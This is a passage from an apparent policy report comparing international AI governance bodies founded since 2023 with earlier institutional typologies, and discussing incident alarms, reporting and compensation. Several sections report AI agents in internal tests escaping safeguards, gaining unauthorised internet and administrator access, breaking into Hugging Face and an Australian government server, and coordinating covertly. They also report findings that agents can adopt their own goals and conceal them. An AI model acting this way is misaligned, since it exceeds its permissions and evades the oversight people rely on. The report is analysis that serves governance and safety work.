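The Hiroshima code covers much the same developers as California's law, although Sabbah and Uziel note that the two use different terms. Companies have been able to report on the code since February 2025. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) wrote a handbook for companies that want to report, with a worksheet they can fill in from materials they already have. A company can therefore reuse an internal safety policy in an international report with few changes. This keeps the work manageable, but Brookings finds that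 the reports are hard to compare and that their purpose and audience are unclear.

A typology of organizations would put the G7 under political consensus-building and the standards bodies under standards. It would have no entry for the developer, which writes the most detailed rules, or for California, the only one of the four that can fine anyone. It would also not show that one company document can help satisfy the other three instruments.

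The standard, the law and the code all call for developers to manage severe risks, but none sets a common limit on how dangerous a model may be, so each developer chooses its own threshold. An international body that only collected safety policies would add little, but one that set a shared threshold, or checked whether developers kept to their own, would do something that none of the four instruments does internationally.

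## How well do the bodies created since 2023 fit the schemes?

When Ho and colleagues, and Maas and Villalobos, published their schemes in 2023, almost none of the new AI institutions in them existed. Governments have since set up a UN scientific panel, a global forum and a network of testing institutes, and have signed a treaty to found a new organization. The models can now be compared with what states have built.

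### Many institutions, little specialization

Johannes Geith, a researcher at Stockholm University, assembled a new dataset of international AI institutions and used it to trace the field from 2015 to 2024. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* describes a regime complex along four dimensions: scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These are roughly how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how far they overlap, and whether any of them ranks above the others. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith 2026) also compares AI with other issues that cross borders.

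According to Guey and colleagues, Geith's 2025 inventory with Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg showed only weak differentiation by function.

"Weak differentiation" could mean that many institutions do the same job, so a few models fill up and the rest stay empty. The empty models may fill over time without any change to the scheme. The phrase could also mean that each institution does a little of everything, so almost every body belongs under several models at once. In that case, the scheme needs to record several functions for each body.

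Geith's data end in 2024, before the two UN bodies and China's organization existed. Adding them would hardly change the averages for more than a hundred institutions, but the three are among the most prominent, and they show both kinds of weak differentiation.

In the comparison below, a body fits fully if one model covers its main work. It fits partially if it does only some of a model's work or works across several models, and it does not fit if no model covers its main work.

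### Two scientific assessments

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They serve in a personal capacity and began their term in February 2026. The Panel's publications do not bind states. The Panel publishes annual reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain, and shorter briefs on emerging issues, according to UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

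In July 2026 the experts issued a preliminary report, which they meant to be "balanced", assessing the empirical evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Their first thematic brief, in September, was about AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, between May and July during a test that OpenAI had initiated. The agents got past the test's safeguards, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and coordinated through a software tool not designed for communication. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

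The experts concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. They also found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they are doing. The brief appeared within three months of the end of the breach, which partly addresses Klein and Patrick's worry that a panel on the IPCC's timetable would always be out of date.

The Panel fully fits the scientific consensus-building model in the seven-model review. It also fits the Commission on Frontier AI in the four-model scheme, except that its mandate excludes the military domain, and Ho and colleagues wanted their Commission to study which AI capabilities could have military uses.

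The International AI Safety Report does similar work less formally. States at the Bletchley summit asked for it in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the Panel, it leaves policy choices to governments.

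The Report is easy to classify under the seven-model review. It only partly fits the Commission, because Ho and colleagues wanted consensus on both opportunities and risks, while the Report mainly covers the risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce them. Its narrower subject is closer to "frontier AI" than the Panel's is.

In the two assessments, experts found plenty of evidence to review and could describe disagreements where they existed. This suggests that critics of an IPCC for AI overstated their objection that there was too little evidence to assess. However, a scientific body can do its work and still lack the support of the country with the leading AI companies, as the United States voted against the Panel's appointment.

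Agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel and both groups read much the same research. The main difference is political, because the Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote.

### Forums for governments

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss AI with one another and with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027. The Panel's reports are meant to inform its discussions.

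Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules. In August, before the autumn's calls for a further framework, Magliveras saw no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. The two leading AI powers were also far apart at the first session. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

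The Dialogue is a clear example of political consensus-building, so it fits the seven-model review fully. The four-model scheme has no place for it, because none of its institutions is a forum where governments try to agree. Guey and colleagues code the Dialogue and the Panel as a single case, since one resolution founded both. Separating them is better for most purposes, because the Panel consists of experts who assess evidence, while the Dialogue is where governments argue about what to do.

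Existing UN bodies have taken up AI too. In the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, as NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. The Council can therefore discuss security questions outside the Panel's mandate. It can also bind states, but this meeting was only a briefing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

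The AI summits are looser still. They have no charter or permanent secretariat, and their emphasis has changed from host to host:

- At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks.
- At Paris in February 2025, the emphasis moved to economic opportunity and access, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement.
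- At New Delhi in February 2026, the official theme was AI's "impact", with much attention to poorer countries.

The summits also fit political consensus-building fully and have no equivalent in the four-model scheme. Their most lasting product may be other institutions, since the Bletchley summit led to the Safety Report and the Seoul summit to an agreement to connect national AI safety institutes. A scheme that records only what a body does itself leaves this out and so understates how useful the summits have been.

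### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The old name, which Guey and colleagues still use, had become awkward because the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

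The network has no treaty and no power over its members or over companies. It mainly compares and improves methods for testing advanced AI. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same kinds of test and see where their results differ. The third exercise, in July 2025, was about AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Such comparisons are useful because a small change in how testers set up an agent can change how well it performs.

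The network's nearest match in the four-model scheme is the AI Safety Project. It does some of the research proposed for the Project, but it has no common laboratory or budget on the scale of CERN's, and each institute negotiates its own access to companies' models. In the seven-model review, the network fits partly under joint research and partly under coordination, since its common tests could later become common standards.

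The change of name also shows why an analyst should classify a body by its work rather than its name. Measurement can serve safety research, but it can also help companies sell the same product in several countries. The network's joint exercises are safety research as Ho and colleagues used the term.

### A treaty and a reporting scheme

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has the strongest legal form of the bodies and instruments compared here, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. The EU's ratification, which the Council of Europe announced in May 2026, counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. After that ratification, the treaty still needed four more, at least three of them from member states.

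Ten parties signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI on the first day, in September 2024. Irish Tech News lists them as Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. Membership is potentially global but somewhat conditional, since the signatories recognize in the preamble the value of extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (*Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, in Romanian).

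Once the treaty is in force, each party must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply to public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, a party can apply the same duties or take other suitable measures. It can also exempt activities that protect national security. Each party will report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

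The convention partly fits the Advanced AI Governance Organization model because it sets norms and provides for a mild form of monitoring, in which states report on themselves. But it doesn't set technical standards for advanced AI or provide for inspectors, and it covers much more than the frontier systems Ho and colleagues had in mind. It also partly fits the seven-model review, where it would count as coordination. The review leaves out treaties that create no organization, but the convention's Conference of the Parties is probably enough to qualify.

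The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework has much weaker legal force but is already in use. In October 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions, from testing models before release to protecting them from theft. The OECD asks organizations how they follow the code and publishes their answers. About twenty organizations took part in the first round.

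Reporting is the mildest form of monitoring that Ho and colleagues describe, though here companies report instead of states. That brings the reports closer to the systems that matter, but nobody checks the answers, so the framework does a small part of the Governance Organization's work. Under the categories in the seven-model review, it combines norm-setting with coordination, so it again fits only partly.

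### China's organization becomes a treaty

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) called WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organization for AI. The claim is reasonable if it means a formal organization, because the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier body of governments, had no founding treaty.

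According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries had signed by the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman told Xinhua that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify.

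So "launched" accurately describes the signing but is misleading about the organization. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, as Magliveras explains, and had one on 9 November. The spokesman also said that China was still working to get the organization operating. The June 2026 label "proposed" should now be "signed, awaiting ratification".

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions are to:

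- match supply and demand for AI among member states;
- help countries build their own AI capacity;
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and build policy consensus;
- encourage joint scientific work and open-source AI;
- support global AI governance in step with the UN process;
- cooperate with other international organizations.

This body spans several models in both schemes but has no power to inspect or punish. Under the four-model scheme, it combines the Frontier AI Collaborative's work on access with some of the Governance Organization's work on standards. Under the seven-model review, it has functions from the distribution, coordination, political consensus-building and joint research models.

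People who rely on summaries will classify the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization differently depending on which summary they read. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, lists three main functions: harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open source. A reader of that list would choose coordination. The Chinese spokesman emphasized practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, which suggests distribution of benefits.

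WAICO's members also seem to want different things from it. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that an Indonesian deputy minister described it as part of "equitable technology transfer", while Russia's deputy prime minister hoped to use it to promote Russian AI abroad. Of the original signatories, only China, Brazil, Malaysia and Russia were in the top 30 of a leading index of national AI capacity, so if WAICO does match supply with demand, most of the supply will probably be Chinese.

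WAICO had no programmes of its own to assess by early November. China has announced 5,000 training opportunities over five years and plans for AI cooperation centres in Southeast Asia, Africa and other regions. These are Chinese plans and count as WAICO's only if its Council takes them over.

### Who decides and who pays?

Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that WAICO had not yet settled who would fund it or make its decisions. The agreement specifies both, at least formally.

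A Council of all members makes the decisions, and two-thirds of the members must be present. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, it would need 26 present, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted.

Magliveras worries that if WAICO starts with only three members, two would make a quorum and a single vote could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, since otherwise both would have to agree. The underlying concern is still sound, because two or three governments could adopt the rules and budget of an organization that many others had signed up to join.

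Members will pay annual contributions on a scale modeled on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organizations, and earn revenue from projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's purposes. This safeguard matters because a company that wants to sell AI to member states could help fund WAICO, which matches buyers with sellers.

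These provisions raise WAICO's formalization score from one to three out of five, because it now has a charter, voting rules and a membership rule. Counting the planned secretariat and budget would raise the score to five, but three is fairer until WAICO has staff and money, because the measure is meant to record what is in place.

### Three expectations, checked

Guey and colleagues stated three expectations about WAICO in advance, so that later events could test their reading of it.

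The first was that members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. This has held. The original 29 include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, and none of the first 37 signatories belongs to the G7, the EU or the OECD.

They also expected WAICO to set no values-based or political condition for joining. The agreement supports this expectation, since it opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. But the Council must approve each application. If it applies its ordinary voting rule, just over a third of the members voting could keep a country out, so WAICO's openness will depend partly on how the Council decides applications.

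The last expectation was little overlap in membership with the Global Partnership on AI. Three of the original 29 signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, also belong to the partnership. That is a small overlap, although Guey and colleagues never said how small it had to be.

All three expectations have held so far, but they were fairly safe because reports were already circulating about which regions the invited countries came from, and China had said for a year that WAICO would be open to all. A harder test would have been whether countries treat WAICO as an alternative to Western-led groups, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and supply chains, on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). The minister who signed for Kazakhstan, Zhaslan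 Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention, as the Dutch Treaty Database shows. Indonesia's economics minister called WAICO and Pax Silica "not necessarily at odds".

Guey and colleagues considered whether WAICO might compete with the Western clubs, complement the UN, or serve as a place where developing countries coordinate their positions. They thought the last was most likely. The agreement's emphasis on capacity and shared policy is consistent with that, and the double memberships count against the idea of two closed camps.

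### Where each body fits

The table below puts the eight cases together. Legal force is the position in late 2026.

| Body | Members | Legal force | Four-model scheme | Seven-model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Advisory | Full: Commission | Full: scientific consensus |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | None | Absent | Full: political consensus |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts; some 30 countries nominate advisers | Advisory | Partial: Commission | Full: scientific consensus |
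| Network of testing institutes | 9 countries and the EU | None | Partial: Safety Project | Partial: joint research, coordination |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Treaty, not in force | Partial: Governance Organization | Partial: coordination |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7; companies that volunteer | Voluntary | Partial: Governance Organization | Partial: political consensus, coordination |
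| AI summits | Vary with the host | Political declarations | Absent | Full: political consensus |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Treaty, not in force | Partial: Collaborative, Governance Organization | Partial: distribution and three others |

The seven-model review has four full fits and no absences, while the four-model scheme has one full fit and two absences. This is partly because the review has more categories and defines institutions very broadly. Ho and colleagues were also designing bodies the world might need, so an absence can mean that states have built something else rather than that the scheme is wrong. Still, the lack of a political forum model makes the scheme weaker at describing what exists, since forums are what governments have found easiest to create.

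The partial fits have different causes. WAICO has too many functions for any one model. The network and the reporting framework each perform only some of a model's functions, so classifying them under that model makes them look more powerful than they are. "Partial" is therefore a poor summary unless the entry also lists the functions each body performs.

### Repeated functions and missing ones

Comparing functions instead of models shows the gaps more clearly. The next table uses the same ten functions as the earlier comparison of schemes.

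| Function | Who does it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | UN Panel; Safety Report | Military AI |
| Build political agreement | Global Dialogue; summits; G7; WAICO (planned) | A forum whose role both the United States and China accept |
| Set and harmonize standards | G7 code; network, for test methods; convention and WAICO (planned) | A common limit on dangerous capabilities |
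| Help states apply standards | WAICO (planned) | A working programme |
| Monitor compliance | Companies report on themselves; states will do so under the convention | Anyone who checks the reports |
| Control inputs | None of the eight | An international register of chips or large training runs |
| Build confidence between rival states | None of the eight | A standing institution |
| Warn of emergencies and respond | UN Panel, after the event | An alarm system and a coordinated response |
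| Do research together | Network, through joint tests | A shared laboratory |
| Share access and benefits | WAICO (planned) | A working programme |

Scientific assessment, political discussion and standards all have more than one provider. This duplication strains poorer countries most, but it also has some benefit. After the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, their institutes could still run joint tests through the network, which did not depend on it.

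Two of the empty rows need qualifying because states have acted outside the eight bodies. NYU CIC mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which may provide some warning and confidence-building, but only for two countries. Pax Silica, which had 24 members in Starr's list, deals with chip supply, and several governments restrict chip exports. But a group of allies securing its own supplies is very different from an international body that tracks where chips go.

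The pattern of bodies created since 2023 is almost the reverse of the pattern of proposals. Of the 54 entries counted earlier in the review by Maas and Villalobos, 30 were for enforcement or joint research, but states have since created no inspectorate or shared laboratory. Scientific and political consensus-building together had only 11 entries, yet all four full fits belong to those two models. Frequent proposals for a kind of institution are therefore no sign that governments will build it, and may even show that writers keep returning to a problem states have left unsolved.

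The UN Advisory Body's ranking by "hardness" describes the bodies created since 2023 better than either set of models. States have created bodies for the easier functions, such as scientific assessment and work on common standards, but almost none for verification and enforcement. A small network works on cross-border testing, which is in the middle of the ranking. The fit is partly due to the Advisory Body's own influence, because its report recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and the General Assembly then created both.

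## Which functions and risks do the schemes leave out?

A typology can leave something out because it explicitly excludes it, because nobody has proposed it yet, or because the scheme would have no place for it even if somebody did. The seven-model review explicitly excludes courts. It has a model for emergency response, but only two proposals for it. Neither of the main 2023 schemes includes compensation for people harmed by AI.

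It helps to know why something is missing, because the remedy depends on the reason. Readers can look elsewhere for what a paper excludes, but a nearly empty category needs better proposals, and a function that fits no category requires a change to the scheme.

### What the seven-model review excludes

Maas and Villalobos name thirteen types of institution that they do not cover:

- non-governmental organizations, such as Amnesty International;
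- political and economic unions, such as ASEAN;
- military alliances, such as NATO;
- courts and tribunals, such as the International Criminal Court;
- bodies that settle disputes between states, such as the International Court of Justice;
- cartels, such as the oil exporters' group OPEC;
- organizations that carry out policies or deliver services, such as the World Bank;
- data-gathering organizations, such as the World Meteorological Organization;
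- disaster relief organizations, such as the World Food Programme;
- training organizations, such as the UN Institute for Training and Research;
- organizations that promote norms, such as UNESCO with its World Heritage programme;
- awareness-raising organizations, such as UNAIDS;
- "meta"-organizations that support other organizations, such as the UN Office for Project Services.

The review's stated reason for excluding these types is that people rarely proposed them for AI. This is truer of some types than others. Nemitz uses the institutions of the law of the sea, including an international court, as a model for AI, and the review cites this under coordination. Turner's proposed International Academy for AI Law and Regulation would be a training body, but it appears under political consensus-building. The World Bank and the World Meteorological Organization each appear twice, once as an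 example of an excluded type and once as an example of a model the review covers. Anyone looking for courts or training bodies therefore needs to search the whole review, not just the list of exclusions.

Some of the excluded types of institution could serve functions in AI governance that the seven models barely cover. For example, if a country lost its certificate under Trager and colleagues' scheme and suspected that a rival had arranged it, a dispute settlement body could hear its complaint. Without such a body, the country's main option would be to block the rival's products in return.

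A military alliance could decide in advance whether an attack by AI agents on one member's power grid counts as an attack on all. It could also set common rules for its members' military AI. Countries outside the alliance might well feel less safe as a result.

The few countries that dominate AI chip production could form a cartel to set how many chips they sell and to whom. A functional typology would probably class this as control of inputs, alongside a chip register meant to prevent accidents, even though the cartel's purpose would be income or bargaining power.

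A relief organization could send engineers and spare equipment to a country whose hospitals had lost their computer systems. Poorer countries would gain the most, since their governments are the least likely to have people who can act on a warning.

Maas and Villalobos also leave out treaties that create no organization. These set shared expectations, and each state keeps to them as long as the others do. Dewey discusses a convention that would ban certain kinds of AI development or subject them to strict safety rules. Metzinger wants a global moratorium on artificial suffering, and Carayannis and Draper propose a convention against cyberweapons and weapons based on artificial general intelligence. Leaving these proposals out understates the interest in outright bans in the literature. But reciprocity works only if states can see what the others are doing, so a ban on secret AI development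 would probably need a monitoring body.

### What an emergency function requires

The four-model scheme has no institution for emergencies. Ho and colleagues mention accident response only as a topic that the AI Safety Project might research. Their scheme also lacks a forum where governments negotiate, but this gap has mattered less because governments set up the Global Dialogue and the AI summits anyway.

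Maas and Villalobos suggest two precedents for early warning but don't develop either. One is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The other is the World Health Organization's power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under its International Health Regulations. The table below compares them.

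| Requirement | Nuclear accidents | Health emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | An event that may be an international emergency, judged with a common decision tool |
| Deadline for the first report | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state assesses the event |
| Who reports | The state, including for companies under its jurisdiction | The state, though the WHO can also follow up reports from others |
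| Contact points | Available continuously | Available continuously |
| Further information | Cause, likely development, weather, protective measures | Cases, deaths, laboratory results, health measures |
| Who declares an emergency | Nobody; the IAEA passes on the report | The WHO's Director-General, with advice from an Emergency Committee |
| What follows | The reporting state answers questions from affected states | Temporary recommendations, which are not binding |

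The nuclear system does little more than issue warnings, while the health system also helps when a government is slow or reluctant to report. The WHO can ask a state to verify an outside report, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses help and the danger is serious enough, the WHO can share its information with other countries. The state also cannot veto an emergency declaration. If it and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes to the Emergency Committee procedure.

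That procedure involves a lot of judgment, because an emergency must be "extraordinary", put other states at risk and potentially need a coordinated response. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues examined nine events that the WHO had considered declaring emergencies.

### When should an AI incident trigger an alarm?

A trigger for international action is harder to define for AI than for radiation, which can be measured, or smallpox, where a single case must be reported to the WHO. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to define one in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, with eight criteria that a user applies in sequence. The possible results are to escalate the incident to international coordination, to alert other countries, or to take no international action.

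Three kinds of incident would count as urgent before anyone had confirmed harm: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its system. Gomez and colleagues argue that waiting for proof is a mistake when there is little time to act, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage.

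Of the ten incidents tested against the criteria, five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often such a system would fail, but they show several ways it can. Most of the triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's law require harm to have already occurred. One of California's thresholds is over 50 people killed or badly injured, or over $1 billion worth of property destroyed, so a serious but smaller incident can fall below it.

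Assessing incidents one at a time can also hide the scale of a harm. At the peak of one episode, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour. A single image might seem a moderate harm, but Gomez and colleagues would assess the images together because they had the same cause. For continuous harms, such as some users' emotional dependence on chatbots, they suggest raising an alarm when the rate changes abnormally, since the alarm would otherwise sound constantly or never.

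### Who would know about it?

An alarm also depends on someone noticing the incident. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government statistics service on 18 June 2026, during an internal test. Its task was to find figures on spending on medicines. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but it had gained enough access to write files to the server. OpenAI discovered the break-in 54 days later, and another 30 days of delay followed.

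A treaty like the nuclear convention could not have shortened the first delay, because nobody knew there was anything to report. It might have shortened the second, but the duty to warn Australia would have fallen on the United States, which can pass on only what a company tells it. An international duty on states to warn each other therefore needs national laws that require companies to report to their governments.

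Some jurisdictions have begun to create a system for reporting AI incidents. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes companies less reluctant to file one.

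Countries also need arrangements with one another, because copies of an AI system that has escaped control would almost certainly be running in more than one country. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether countries' computer emergency teams belong to an international network, and whether countries have signed agreements to share information about AI risks and taken part in multinational exercises involving AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches responses to classes of incident, but says that one of its main limitations is that it doesn't discuss international coordination.

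### Disputes, money and compensation

The nuclear convention's procedure for disputes is slow. States must first consult one another. If they have not settled the matter after a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out of these options. This could settle whether a government should have given a warning, but only long after the accident. An AI company could not use such a procedure to contest an order to withdraw a model, because it is open only to states and the IAEA. Gutierrez's arbitration board is better suited to that, since developers could use it too.

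Financing is easy to overlook because functional typologies usually treat money as a means of doing something else. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. The fund's classification would depend more on its terms than on its name, which suggests distribution of benefits. Maas and Villalobos observe that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund shape domestic policy by attaching conditions to loans, and an AI fund could do the same with grants.

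States also find it hard to agree on funding. When they revised the International Health Regulations in 2024, developing countries asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing ones. A proposal that includes help for poorer countries but does not specify who will pay for it therefore has an important gap.

Compensation is a bigger gap, because it does not fit easily into an existing function. Someone has to establish which system caused the harm, who was responsible and how much they owe. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because developers trained them on data from richer countries. Differing national rules make it harder to agree on who is responsible when such harm crosses a border.

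Two proposals would fill part of this gap. Chesterman's agency would trace those responsible for "rogue" AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the World Internet Conference, calls for countries to share information, investigate together and collect evidence under common procedures, with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as the precedent. Neither includes a way to decide who pays. Stone asks what OpenAI owed the Australian officials who had to deal with the break-in, but no international body is responsible for settling that question.

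A good reason to keep compensation separate from early warning is that companies expecting to pay for every incident they report have an incentive to report late or vaguely. The nuclear convention does not cover compensation, and an AI convention could also leave it out at first. One system could still include both functions if different people handled them.

### How could a mandate keep up?

Maas and Villalobos ask what rules should govern changes to an institution's mandate as AI develops, but do not answer the question. The two emergency systems take opposite approaches to such changes.

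To amend the nuclear convention, a majority of its members must request a conference, and two-thirds of all members must adopt the change there. The amendment then binds only the states that accept it. Amendments to the health regulations bind every member that does not object in time. Members now have ten months to object, and changes take effect after twelve months.

The second method is faster and requires less of each government, but it doesn't guarantee common rules. Eleven countries, including the United States, had rejected the 2024 amendments by the time they took effect in September 2025. Seven of the eleven said they needed their parliaments' approval first. An AI body with such a procedure could end up with different rules for the countries that build the most advanced systems. The procedure may also be too slow for AI, which can change a lot in a year.

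Founders could avoid frequent amendments by giving an institution a broad mandate. The institution could then adapt more easily, but states would have to trust it with powers without knowing how it would later use them.

### Power in the wrong hands

Howard fears that centralized control over frontier AI would have illiberal effects, an objection that is partly about this kind of trust. The risk is greatest for proposals such as MAGIC, whose members would hold the only advanced AI in the world.

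Functional schemes have trouble showing this risk because they record what an institution does, but power depends on who controls the institution. Two laboratories could have the same functions even if one answered to all its members and the other to a single government. Tallberg and colleagues want researchers to ask whether AI governance is democratic and just, both in how people make the rules and in what the rules do. The typologies based on centralization and membership could include this if they also recorded voting rules, rights of appeal and outside supervision. Whitfield's proposal, for example, includes a parliamentary assembly to oversee the treaty's operation.

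An institution can spread power in one way and concentrate it in another. The Frontier AI Collaborative, for example, might moderate the power of rival states, but the people who ran it would control its technology. A full description would have to cover both effects.

Companies might also capture an institution, as Roberts and colleagues warn. Unconditional funding would stop a company from buying a particular decision from Chowdhury's governance body with a donation, but the body could still rely on companies for information and staff, which can give them just as much influence. This risk fits best in the frameworks based on actors and instruments, since they already cover who writes the rules and who benefits.

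### Military AI and unreleased models

Institutions and proposals often exclude military AI. The UN Scientific Panel, WAICO and the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues all leave it out. The framework of Gomez and colleagues follows existing legal exemptions, so it excluded an incident of military AI targeting before anyone could assess the incident's severity. Each exclusion may be sensible for the institution, but together they leave very few bodies to address a large subject.

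Tallberg and colleagues say military AI needs international attention because autonomous weapons could shift the balance of power, and because states with looser rules may gain an advantage, which puts pressure on others to loosen theirs. Hickok and colleagues report that, in a separate UN process, a group of government experts is working towards a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that don't comply with humanitarian law. Such a ban would not cover AI used for planning or intelligence.

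The seven-model review can accommodate military AI fairly easily. It already classifies Whitfield's inspectorate, which would concentrate on military systems, under enforcement, along with several measures for building confidence between armed forces. The four-model scheme would need more changes, because Ho and colleagues mention limits on military AI only as something states might accept in return for access to the Collaborative's technology.

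Many rules apply only when a company sells or releases a product, so they don't cover models that companies use internally before release. The agent that entered the Australian system was part of an internal OpenAI test. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes between detecting a problem inside a developer's own environment and detecting one that began elsewhere. Australia needed the second kind of detection, because it had no access to the test and no reason to know about it.

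Both 2023 schemes could cover unreleased models without a new category. Ho and colleagues define standards as rules for developing AI as well as deploying it, and Maas and Villalobos include the production of dangerous technology under enforcement. Some individual proposals do leave a gap, because an agency that only restricts deployment might see a model too late. An agency that approves large training runs, as PauseAI wants, would see it before release.

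### Should a typology include all of this?

A typology of proposals can sort only what people have proposed, and one that listed every possible function would be useless as a guide. Adding the thirteen excluded types to the seven models would give twenty categories, many of them nearly empty, and would not help a government decide what to build or where to begin.

The seven-model review has a good defence, because Maas and Villalobos included a category for emergencies but other writers had proposed almost no institutions that fit it. This defence works less well for the four-model scheme. Ho and colleagues started from what the world might need, so they could have listed early warning even if nobody had proposed an institution for it. They do say, though, that their list is not exhaustive.

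The incidents of 2026 help show which gaps have already mattered and which are only possible. Besides the breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia, OpenAI told UN Trade and Development about activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. The UN body responded by calling for mandatory reporting, according to *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (Arete News, 2026). In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases and a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

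Existing laws did not fill the gap. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes what happened after the Hugging Face breach in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Californian officials said the breach did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited. They produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered.

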